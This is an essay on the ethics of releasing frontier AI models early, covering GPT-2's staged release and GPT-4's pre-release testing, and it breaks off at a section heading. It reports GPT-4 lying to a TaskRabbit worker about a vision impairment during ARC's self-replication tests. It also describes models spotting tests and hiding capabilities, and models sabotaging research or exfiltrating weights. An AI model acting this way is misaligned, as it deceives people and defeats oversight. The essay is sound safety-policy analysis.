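# Releasing a highly capable AI model too early: the ethical arguments and who is responsible

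## What a release is and why it might be wrong

A company that has trained a new artificial intelligence (AI) model must decide who else may use it, in what form and when. For a long time, AI researchers hardly treated this as a decision. They published their results and put the code and trained model online, as their colleagues expected. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with people in the field, Shevlane writes that models were shared with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people saw them as scientific findings rather than as machines that might be hazardous.

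OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, now keep their most capable models on computers they control, and each new model can renew the dispute over whether releasing it is wrong. Critics hold that releasing a model more capable than any before it can be morally wrong, because the developer exposes everyone to a danger that nobody understands well or can undo. Defenders reply that society learns to live with AI by using it, or that holding models back concentrates power in a few companies and shifts the danger to inside those companies.

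The dispute is about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They can write, program and answer questions in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, explains how developers build them. A model is a network of simple units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples until the outputs improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a set of files that anyone can copy.

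Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it with some further training, known as fine-tuning. They can therefore get around the safeguards that limit misuse. Filters and monitoring work only while users have to go through the developer's computers. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it.

### The forms of release

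A release is anything that lets people outside the developer use a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and describes a tension across that range between concentrating power and reducing risk. The most important ethical difference between the levels is how much the developer can still undo.

Developers use a model themselves before they release it, which is called internal deployment. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before the public could. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. At this stage the developer can retrain the model, switch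 it off or delete it, but it cannot undo everything. Delaney and colleagues describe how an employee, or the model itself, might sabotage research or smuggle out the weights. Some staff also work with versions that have no safeguards. Outsiders see little of this. The terminology is also unsettled, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, notes that the word "deploy" can often cover more than a public release.

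A restricted release gives access to selected organisations, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners. The developer knows who the users are and can cut any of them off, but it cannot take back what they have already learned or made with the model. Staged release is more a schedule than a separate kind of access. The developer starts with smaller versions or a small group of users, checks what happens, and then releases larger versions or admits more users. It can stop between steps, but it cannot recall weights it has already published.

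Hosted access is the form of release most people know. The model stays on the developer's computers or a cloud company's, and people use it through a chat application or through other companies' software that sends it requests. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do if such a model proves dangerous after release: block particular users, cap the number of requests, filter outputs or remove features, forbid certain uses, and finally shut the model down. Shutting a model down gets harder as customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, when hardly anyone had built anything on either. Withdrawing a model that emergency services rely on could lead to deaths, and a company that withdraws its model may lose customers to a less careful rival.

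A hosted model's capabilities can also spread beyond its developer's control. A competitor can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have transferred strong capabilities this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Thieves might also take the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

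In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download and loses nearly all of these controls. Hosting sites can delete the files, which deters casual misuse, but people who already have a copy keep it, and the developer cannot monitor what they do or make them install a fix. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. They also list benefits. Outsiders can audit the model, researchers can study its inner workings, hospitals can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and the power to build with AI spreads beyond a few firms. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes expertise and expensive hardware, so Tse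 and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

### The argument against early release

Critics differ in what they fear and in how much they ask of developers. Their case can nonetheless take a common form:

1. The release exposes many people to serious harm.
2. The developer does not know how likely that harm is.
3. The people at risk have not agreed to bear it.
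4. Nobody can fully undo the release.
5. Waiting would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

Therefore, releasing the model now is wrong.

Much of this argument comes from *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Häggström (2025), who has human extinction in mind. The argument also applies to smaller harms, such as an epidemic that an amateur started with a model's help or a wave of attacks on hospitals and power grids. It needs a moral principle to get from the premises to the conclusion, roughly that one may not impose a serious and unmeasured risk on others without their agreement when waiting would reduce that risk with little sacrifice. The release of GPT-4 seriously raised the question of how far that principle holds. The argument also needs the fifth premise, because the first four describe a danger but give no reason to think that a later release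 would be any better.

The second premise, that the odds are unknown, has the most technical support. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but Häggström gives three reasons why these tests cannot establish the odds. First, no finite set of tests covers everything users will try. Second, a model that can tell it is being tested may hide what it can do, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Third, testers have to use the model, so one that is dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate them during the test. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

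If people have used a model for years without disaster, that is some evidence that it is safe. The record of earlier models is much weaker evidence about a new model that can do what none of them could. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an analysis of open-weight models, warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety, which is a little too strong for models that have been in use for years.

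### Where the replies aim

Some defenders argue that the release has little marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the risk people already face from existing tools. If people can already learn how to grow a dangerous virus from older models and a library, one more model that explains it changes little. Bengio and colleagues agree that marginal risk is relevant but find it hard to measure, because that requires estimating what would have happened without the release. They add that small increases in risk can accumulate over a series of releases, even if each release is acceptable on its own.

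A related reply is that others will build equally capable models anyway. Forrest, in *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, wrote that other models would match Mythos's abilities, that some might have done so already, and that they might not all be American. If so, premise 5 is doubtful, because one company's delay adds little safety. Forrest concluded instead that the country should hurry to protect its critical infrastructure, and even a short delay might help with that. Häggström lists "someone else will" among the motives that drive companies to race, and insists that explaining conduct does not excuse it. The disagreement depends partly on how long rivals would take to catch up if the leading company held back.

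OpenAI's defence is iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive models publicly so that the developer and society learn from their use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes progress as continuous, so that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In an earlier account of its first two years of offering language models to outsiders, the company said that real use had taught it things about misuse that it could not have learned otherwise. On this view, the developer does lack knowledge before release, but waiting will not supply it, because it comes only from use. The defence is strongest where each model is a small step beyond the last and people can survive and correct early mistakes. Critics doubt that these conditions hold for a model with new and dangerous abilities.

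Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had a different objection to the company's statement. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought it inclined OpenAI to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Häggström instead puts the burden of proof on developers, who he thinks should demonstrate before release that the risk is small. The choice matters because if no test can settle the question, whichever side has to prove its case will lose.

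Hardly anyone could claim that the whole public has consented to a release, but defenders can reply that the third premise asks too much. Häggström partly agrees, conceding that no large engineering project could go ahead if every person had a veto. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which informed voters weigh the risks of AI, and he finds that missing too. Defenders can dispute the fourth premise by pointing to hosted access, which the developer can withdraw.

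Other defenders accept that waiting would lower some risks but argue that it would do too much harm. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay against regulating the development of models, warns that restrictions could create a disastrous imbalance of power, and that their effects, too, might be impossible to undo. Delaney and colleagues give some support to the complaint that models kept inside companies are also dangerous. They expect companies to grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, which would widen the gap between what insiders have and what the public knows about. However, they recommend regular reporting on internal use rather than earlier release.

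*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The post estimates that releasing them would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, with much uncertainty. It still judges the benefits to be probably larger, because outside researchers could use the weights to work out how to keep later, far more powerful systems under control. But it also calls such a release "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a citizens' assembly, makes the decision. So someone can think a release is beneficial on balance and still think the company had no right to decide on it alone.

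### Four things that may be irreversible

People who say that a release "cannot be undone" may mean any of four things, some of which could be true even if others are false.

The most obvious risk is that copies of the model will spread. After an open-weight release, for practical purposes, this can't be undone. Under hosted access, copies don't spread unless someone steals the weights, though distillation can reproduce some of the model's capabilities.

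Switching off a model stops it from causing further harm but cannot undo harm already done, such as deaths or the theft of secrets. This is true for every form of access, including internal deployment, so being able to withdraw a model only partly answers the fourth premise. How much it answers depends on how fast the harm happens and whether anyone notices in time.

A release also shows that such a model is possible. Competitors who doubted a method learn that it works, and they will still know this if the developer withdraws the model. Publishing the weights reveals more, because experts can work out some of the developer's techniques from them. But even announcing the model without releasing it shows others that it can be built.

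The competitive response comes last. Rivals act on that knowledge by investing, hiring and bringing their own launches forward. Some critics believe that OpenAI's public success with its chatbot ChatGPT, launched in 2022, set off a race that would otherwise have started years later. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* replies that rivals would have reacted whenever an equivalent product appeared. It leaves open whether a later start would have been safer, since more computing power would then have been available. Unlike the knowledge, the race can be reversed, though with difficulty, because governments or companies could in principle slow it by law or agreement.

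The copies alone can therefore be a reason to object to an open-weight release, but objecting to a hosted release requires one of the other three reasons.

### Who is responsible, and for what

Developers make most release decisions, and they disclose little about themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on openness and found an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year before. A company's board of directors oversees its executives and can usually dismiss them. Each regulator enforces whatever law applies in its own territory, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of published weights as spreading across borders.

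Calling one of these parties responsible can be a moral claim or a legal one. Moral responsibility concerns what a party should have done and whether others can fairly blame it. Legal liability concerns what a court or regulator can make it pay or do. A company can meet every legal requirement and still act wrongly. Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws of California and New York require developers to describe and follow their plans for managing risk, but set no minimum standard for those plans. The law can also fail to address a pressing moral question. Bengio and colleagues, for example, find it unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

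A duty to prevent harm also differs from blame afterwards. The duty applies when the developer makes its decision and depends on what it knew or could have found out. A driver who speeds through a red light and hits nobody has still done wrong, and a reckless release is likewise still reckless if it harms nobody. But if a developer takes every reasonable precaution and people still come to harm, it may deserve little blame while owing the victims help or compensation. Blame is harder to place when many people each contributed a small part to the decision, as they did at OpenAI with GPT-4o.

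## GPT-2, 2019: the first large language model released in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It had 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 8 million web pages. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story with a valley, a fountain and a biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), also listed the model's failings. It sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects only about half of its samples were reasonable.

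Other researchers expected to download the whole GPT-2 model, as was customary at the time. OpenAI instead released a technical paper, a version about 8% of the full size, and the code for generating text with it. The company withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, flood social media with abuse and automate spam.

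The staff who spoke to Shevlane had passed samples around the office during 2018, and some people had urged them not to release the model before that November's American elections. They also expected far more dangerous models within a few years, and wanted the field to practise holding back before it had to. They felt some urgency because Google researchers had just described a related method that might generate long, realistic articles, and OpenAI expected Google to publish in the usual way. In its announcement, OpenAI called its decision to hold back an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

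### The objections

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) describes a largely negative reaction among researchers who work on language. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get attention. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech, accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing science, since nobody could check its results. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, thought that withholding the model made it look more impressive than it was. OpenAI had briefed journalists before most scientists, which made the reaction worse.

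Other critics thought the model was too unreliable to help a propagandist, or so easy to copy that withholding it was pointless. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce it within a month or two.

OpenAI had already acknowledged that others could reproduce the model. It claimed only that fewer would do so at first, which would leave more time for discussion. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company against critics who compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which society had survived. The essay argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

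The charge that OpenAI was hyping GPT-2 was harder to answer. A laboratory that calls its work dangerous also implies that it is important, and Shevlane found that researchers took OpenAI's warning as a bid for scientific credit. They could hardly have taken it otherwise, because a new and powerful capability brings both credit and risk.

Some of these objections conflict. OpenAI was not holding up science if anyone could copy GPT-2, and scientists lost little by waiting if the model was nothing special. The cost of copying it is a bigger problem for OpenAI's position. Copying took roughly $25,000 to $50,000 in computing, so the policy was a bigger obstacle to a poor university department than to a government that wanted propaganda.

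### Four steps in nine months

In February, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its decision again in six months. MIT Technology Review noted that the company began using the term "staged release" in May, when it published the next larger version of GPT-2.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
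| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | A first report on the risks and a model contract for sharing with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the final report |

OpenAI also hoped that the pauses between releases would give everyone else time to adapt. Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied the larger versions. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported what they and these groups had learned.

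Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's text. In an early experiment, a person picked the best samples, and OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found them credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. Kreps and McCain then ran a test without human selection, using 300 stories from each of the three largest versions. Every story continued the first sentence of a report about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and the only editing was by software that removed stray material such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant.

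Readers often noticed mistakes and explained them away, but one objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea had already fought two nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but none indicated that a machine might have written it.

Software was better at detection, but not good enough. A simple program correctly distinguished GPT-2's text from human writing 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's later detector reached about 95% on the largest, but OpenAI thought a platform would need between 99.9% and 99.99%. A detector that mistakes 5% of human writing for GPT-2's would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts. Forgers can also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model or changing how it picks its words.

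Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The text it then generated was fairly consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly after press coverage in February, but no malicious code and no sign that anyone had the skill to carry out the plans. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see what skilled criminals or states were doing, and knew that several governments had experimented with such models. They therefore had fairly good evidence about amateurs but little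 about the people best able to do harm.

These results were not very reassuring about safety, because people believed the text, extremists could adapt the model, and no detector was good enough to use alone. OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and partly because the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the August version's. That second reason, an early form of the argument from marginal risk, depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. The credibility score rose by 0.84 between the May and November versions, and most of that rise came with the August release. OpenAI had said in August that bad findings might change its plans, but it had not said how bad they would have to be.

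### Whose job was it to find the harms?

A staged release requires the developer to identify a capability of the model that is both dangerous and new. Shevlane calls this the identification problem, and thinks that the way AI research works makes it hard to solve. Progress comes in small steps over many papers, so it is rarely clear which step created the danger. One researcher mocked OpenAI for treating GPT-2 as dangerous when it had beaten the previous record on a word-prediction test by only 0.8 points.

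Looking only for new dangers also misses those a model shares with its predecessors. GPT-2 could have helped a government sort through intercepted messages, but existing models were about as good at that, so OpenAI concentrated on fake text. Developers can miss new uses too. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, in stages and worried about surveillance. Users found that CLIP could steer other programs to generate pictures, a use that had not been high on OpenAI's list and that its staff had not worked out themselves. This gives some support to the argument that developers learn about a model by releasing it.

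Many academics thought it was their job to find the risks and that they needed the model to do it. OpenAI's policy staff replied that computer scientists could help detect fake text but knew little about how propaganda brings down governments. Both groups were right about their own subject, but OpenAI could not handle either one alone. In April 2019, a member of its policy team warned a colleague that they had far too little research to make good decisions.

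OpenAI required its four partners to send it their papers 30 days before submission, and it could block publication on safety grounds. The standard contract strictly limited OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited, which was an odd division of responsibility, since OpenAI had created the risk. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. With such a board, researchers would have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering result.

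Some researchers thought the job belonged to neither side. They told Shevlane that governments should deal with misuse, because scientists cannot stop people from using a tool badly. A group at the software company Salesforce argued more carefully that control should not focus on a model's maker, because the model's effects depend mainly on the people who adapt it after release. The group estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, whereas adapting a comparable model to a new task cost about $3.

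OpenAI's staff drew the opposite conclusion from similar figures. Few organisations can afford to train such a model, but almost anyone can afford to adapt it, so the period before release is the last time a small number of people can influence how it is used. This argument seems better, at least for published weights. Even if governments could do more about misuse, a developer is still responsible for taking the precautions that only it can take.

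### Copies by outsiders

OpenAI's policy could work only if other groups able to build a similar model also held back, and several did. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs, two language AI companies, followed OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought the fears were exaggerated. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a model five times larger but published only the code.

In May, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, announced Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. They withheld the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after looking up each person's name on Google. OpenAI had restricted GPT-2 to delay copying, but in this case the restriction helped cause it. The team had wanted to study GPT-2 itself, and built their own model because OpenAI had offered them only limited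 use of one of the smaller versions.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had made his own copy of GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used some $43,000 worth of free computing from Google, which wanted people to train models on its chips. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, explained to him how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still meant to publish. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, told him that whether researchers got used to letting each other be cautious mattered more than GPT-2 itself, which would probably do little harm. That persuaded Leahy to keep his copy private, and it later turned out to be much worse than the original.

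In August, two graduate students at Brown University who were not persuaded by the case for staged release published a model the same size as the full GPT-2 and nearly as good, arguing that attackers could easily do the same. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September without contacting OpenAI's policy team. A senior OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that these models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the last version of GPT-2 in November.

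Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success, because attackers had to wait about four to seven months to download a comparable model. Leaks can shorten such delays. According to Solaiman, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

### The unilateralist's curse

A model becomes public if even one group publishes it, so the least cautious group decides whether it is released. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analysed the general problem three years before GPT-2. It describes several parties who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can take some step alone. Each estimates the value of the step, with some error. If the step is in fact harmful, most will probably see that, but the party with the most optimistic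 estimate may not, and so may act.

Suppose that five laboratories have each trained a model that would do more harm than good if released. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and will release it if so. The chance that a given laboratory gets it right is 0.9, and the chance that all five do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.59. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one releases the model. In general, if each of N parties has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that somebody makes it is

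1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten laboratories, it would be 65%. Nobody in this example is greedy, reckless or more prone to error than the others.

The formula treats the laboratories' mistakes as independent. Real laboratories read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the risk would fall back to 10%. The case of GPT-2 and its copies lay between independence and full agreement, since the Brown students and Salesforce had read OpenAI's reasons and rejected them.

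Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a party in this position should be less willing to act alone than its own judgement suggests. It can share evidence with the others, or defer to the group even if unconvinced. If it cannot talk to them, it can estimate the value of acting, assuming that everyone else has decided against it. In one of their models, a party that shares the decision with three others should act only if it estimates the benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero. Leahy did roughly what they recommend when he gave up his plan for the sake of a common practice.

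Bostrom and colleagues' formula assumes that the step is harmful. If it is beneficial, a party that acts alone helps everyone, and deferring to the majority only delays the benefit. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post written in reply, defends acting alone, and Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether some of their historical examples turned out badly. However, a majority that wrongly delays a release can still be persuaded later, while argument cannot undo a mistaken release of weights.

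### Was it a false alarm?

The widespread misuse that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not occur. From late August 2019, anyone could download a copy close to the full model, and no visible wave of machine-made propaganda followed. Although this is a rough test, it suggests that at least the last months of OpenAI's delay probably achieved little.

OpenAI may still have been right to wait, even though GPT-2 proved harmless. Imagine ten models, each with a one-in-ten chance of causing serious harm unless its developer first takes six months to find and fix the problem. If all ten developers wait, on average nine will have waited for nothing, and they will look foolish afterwards. Waiting is still worthwhile if the serious harm would be more than ten times as bad as one six-month delay. We can't learn much from one harmless model about whether the odds were close to one in ten. OpenAI's staff also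 wanted practice as much as protection, and any mistakes they made with a harmless model would do little damage.

The most serious reply is that waiting does harm beyond the delay, because each warning that comes to nothing may make people less likely to heed the next. Shevlane quotes a researcher who compared overstating what AI can do to running up credit card debt with the public's trust, and another who warned in 2020 about crying wolf. Critics made the same charge in 2026, when Anthropic gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before anyone else, and they cited GPT-2 as the earlier scare.

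It is hard to say how much the GPT-2 episode reduced trust in later warnings, because nobody can observe how people would have taken them otherwise. OpenAI had been open about its uncertainty, but this was lost once the story became that of an AI too dangerous to release. The company had made such a story more likely by briefing reporters first. The charge that it damaged trust is a better argument about how to warn than for releasing models at once. A developer that states how likely it thinks the harm is, and which findings would change its mind, has less to retract if the harm doesn't occur.

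The episode seems to have made it easier for AI companies to be cautious. Microsoft trained a model with 17 billion parameters in early 2020 and did not publish the weights. An OpenAI employee attributed this to worries about the misuse of generated text. Google held back a chatbot the same year while it weighed the risks. OpenAI stopped releasing its best models in stages of increasing size. Training GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, took more than 100 times as much computing, so students could not build their own copies. In June 2020, OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 on its own servers instead of publishing the weights.

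## GPT-4, 2023: was the release a gamble with other people's lives?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and, as with GPT-3, kept it on servers it controlled. Paying ChatGPT users could try it that day. OpenAI had worried about propaganda since GPT-2. It now also worried that a model might copy itself to other computers and earn the money to keep running, and it had asked outsiders to test GPT-4 for this ability. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of it.

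Häggström thinks that "probably safe", which is good enough for most products, falls far short when a mistake could end human life. His essay is dated 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, and is mainly about that model. He uses GPT-4 as his example of a developer going ahead with a release without knowing whether the model was safe.

### The taxi and the atomic bomb

Häggström begins with an imagined taxi ride. A drawbridge has started to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the driver, you and the two relatives beside you. Anyone sane would decline. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason to hold back, because the risk in the taxi is known, it threatens four people rather than 8 billion, and the driver asks them first. He grants that a new model may do far more good than saving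 five minutes, but he doesn't think this outweighs these differences.

Häggström's second comparison is with Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Some physicists on the project had wondered whether the heat would make nitrogen in the air fuse, starting a reaction that might spread through the whole atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Häggström finds this eerily similar to the release of GPT-4, which also went ahead although OpenAI had remarked that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

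Häggström concludes that the leading companies' whole rush towards more powerful AI is impermissible. Applied to GPT-4 alone, his version of the argument against early release would run:

1. An AI system that can spread and gather resources by itself, and that pursues goals nobody intended, could kill everyone.
2. OpenAI had not ruled out that GPT-4 was such a system.
3. Nobody could reliably say how small the chance was.
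4. The people at risk had not agreed to it, either directly or through elections.
5. Developers whose project might kill everyone must show beforehand that the risk is small.

Therefore, OpenAI acted wrongly in releasing GPT-4, even though no catastrophe followed.

Some readers will reject the first premise because a chatbot only produces text. Häggström replies that people already connect models to the internet, and that a persuasive enough system could get humans to act for it. The second premise depends on what OpenAI knew in March 2023.

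### What the testers found

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent six months on safety work before the release. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then gave the model tasks that a model spreading on its own might need to do, such as tricking a particular person with a fraudulent message, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces.

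The testers gave GPT-4 a lot of help because they wanted to know what a better-equipped version could do. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview about the tests, Barnes said that a person acted as the model's web browser, following its instructions on where to click. Sometimes a person picked the most promising of several options the model had produced, or corrected an invented fact to see whether the model would then succeed.

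In one famous exchange, GPT-4 needed a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it messaged a worker on the odd-job service TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that a human had suggested and helped with some of these actions. GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie at the right moment, but running a fraud takes much more. Barnes recalled that its plan for an email scam had the steps in the wrong order, with the link sent out before the fake website existed. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves.

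However, ARC never tested the version that OpenAI released. That version could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. ARC also could not fine-tune the model, though doing so might have removed some of its mistakes. OpenAI's own staff tested the release version for harmful behaviour on 10 March, four days before the launch. The company wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgement" was possible. This admission supports Häggström's argument better than the sentence he quotes, which covers a list of risks from privacy to cyberattacks.

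Premise 2 is true as stated, because OpenAI had not ruled the danger out. But OpenAI had good reasons to think the danger was very unlikely. GPT-4 failed at basic steps even with human help, and it would have needed other abilities besides copying itself to threaten humanity. The weights also stayed on a separate server, and ARC's program reached them by sending requests. Copies of that program would have had to do the same, so OpenAI could have cut them off if it noticed them. A copy could have switched to an open-source model on its own server, but the open models of early 2023 were much weaker.

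*GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, completed none of the self-copying tasks in 100 attempts, although it managed some of the steps. OpenAI could not have had this result in March 2023, but it suggests that ARC's cautious conclusion was correct.

### How well the Trinity comparison holds

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the physicists' report to 1946, the year after the Trinity test, so nobody at Trinity could have ignored its call for further work. The physicists' earlier calculations, done during the war, had convinced most of the project's scientists. But Edward Teller, one of the three physicists, wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test because they had then been extrapolating further from what they knew. Despite this correction, Häggström's main point still holds that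 the people in charge had good reasons for confidence but weren't certain.

The physicists had a better kind of reason than OpenAI did. They used a theory of how hot air gains and loses energy to calculate that it would radiate energy faster than fusion could supply it. When they were unsure of a number, they chose one that exaggerated the danger, and they still found a margin of safety. Nobody has a comparable theory for calculating what a language model will be able to do, so ARC could only try some tasks and see whether the model failed. Its testers also leaned towards caution by helping the model, but they could not say how large their margin of safety was.

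For this reason, some critics treat Trinity as a standard to meet. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark and others want AI companies to do calculations like those done before Trinity before they release superintelligent systems.

The comparison is also unfair to OpenAI because the company could withdraw GPT-4 after release, while nobody can stop an atomic explosion once it has started. OpenAI would probably have had time to withdraw the model in most of the ways a model this unreliable could have gone wrong.

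### Expected deaths

Some risk is unavoidable, so the fifth premise needs an account of how small is small enough. One approach is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. If a release had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. The probability is only illustrative, because nobody has a credible figure for GPT-4. The result also doesn't settle the question, because people accept cars for their benefits even though cars kill over a million people a year.

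Adding up expected deaths may even understate the wrong. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007), Sven Ove Hansson compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second has half as many expected deaths, yet it seems reasonable to prefer the first to avoid the larger disaster. Someone who thinks this way about fifty deaths will be even more reluctant to gamble with everyone's life.

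The method breaks down when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are enormous. Häggström mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10^16 people could yet live on Earth. If they count too, the expected toll of a one-in-a-million risk rises from 8,000 to 10 billion. If humanity might settle other galaxies, even a probability of 10^−30 gives an expected toll in the trillions. But even crossing the street probably has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, so taking these calculations literally would rule out ordinary activities. A chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped to start a world war.

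Defenders of the release can push this objection further. If a one-in-a-million chance of disaster forbids a release, then a one-in-a-million chance that the model will help prevent some other disaster might require it. Tiny probabilities could then justify any decision, including the release the critic opposes. Häggström accepts much of this. He thinks the calculation deserves serious weight, but he does not rest his case on the 8,000 deaths. He also thinks the danger from advanced AI is far from tiny, and puts it above 10% on the current course of development. That estimate answers the objection for AI development as a whole, but it is not an estimate of the risk from GPT-4.

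The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development wipes out humanity, because other things might destroy it anyway and AI could help protect against them. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release had an independent 2% chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. A limit on risk therefore has to cover all developers and all their models together, and no single company can enforce that.

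### Consent and fair exchange

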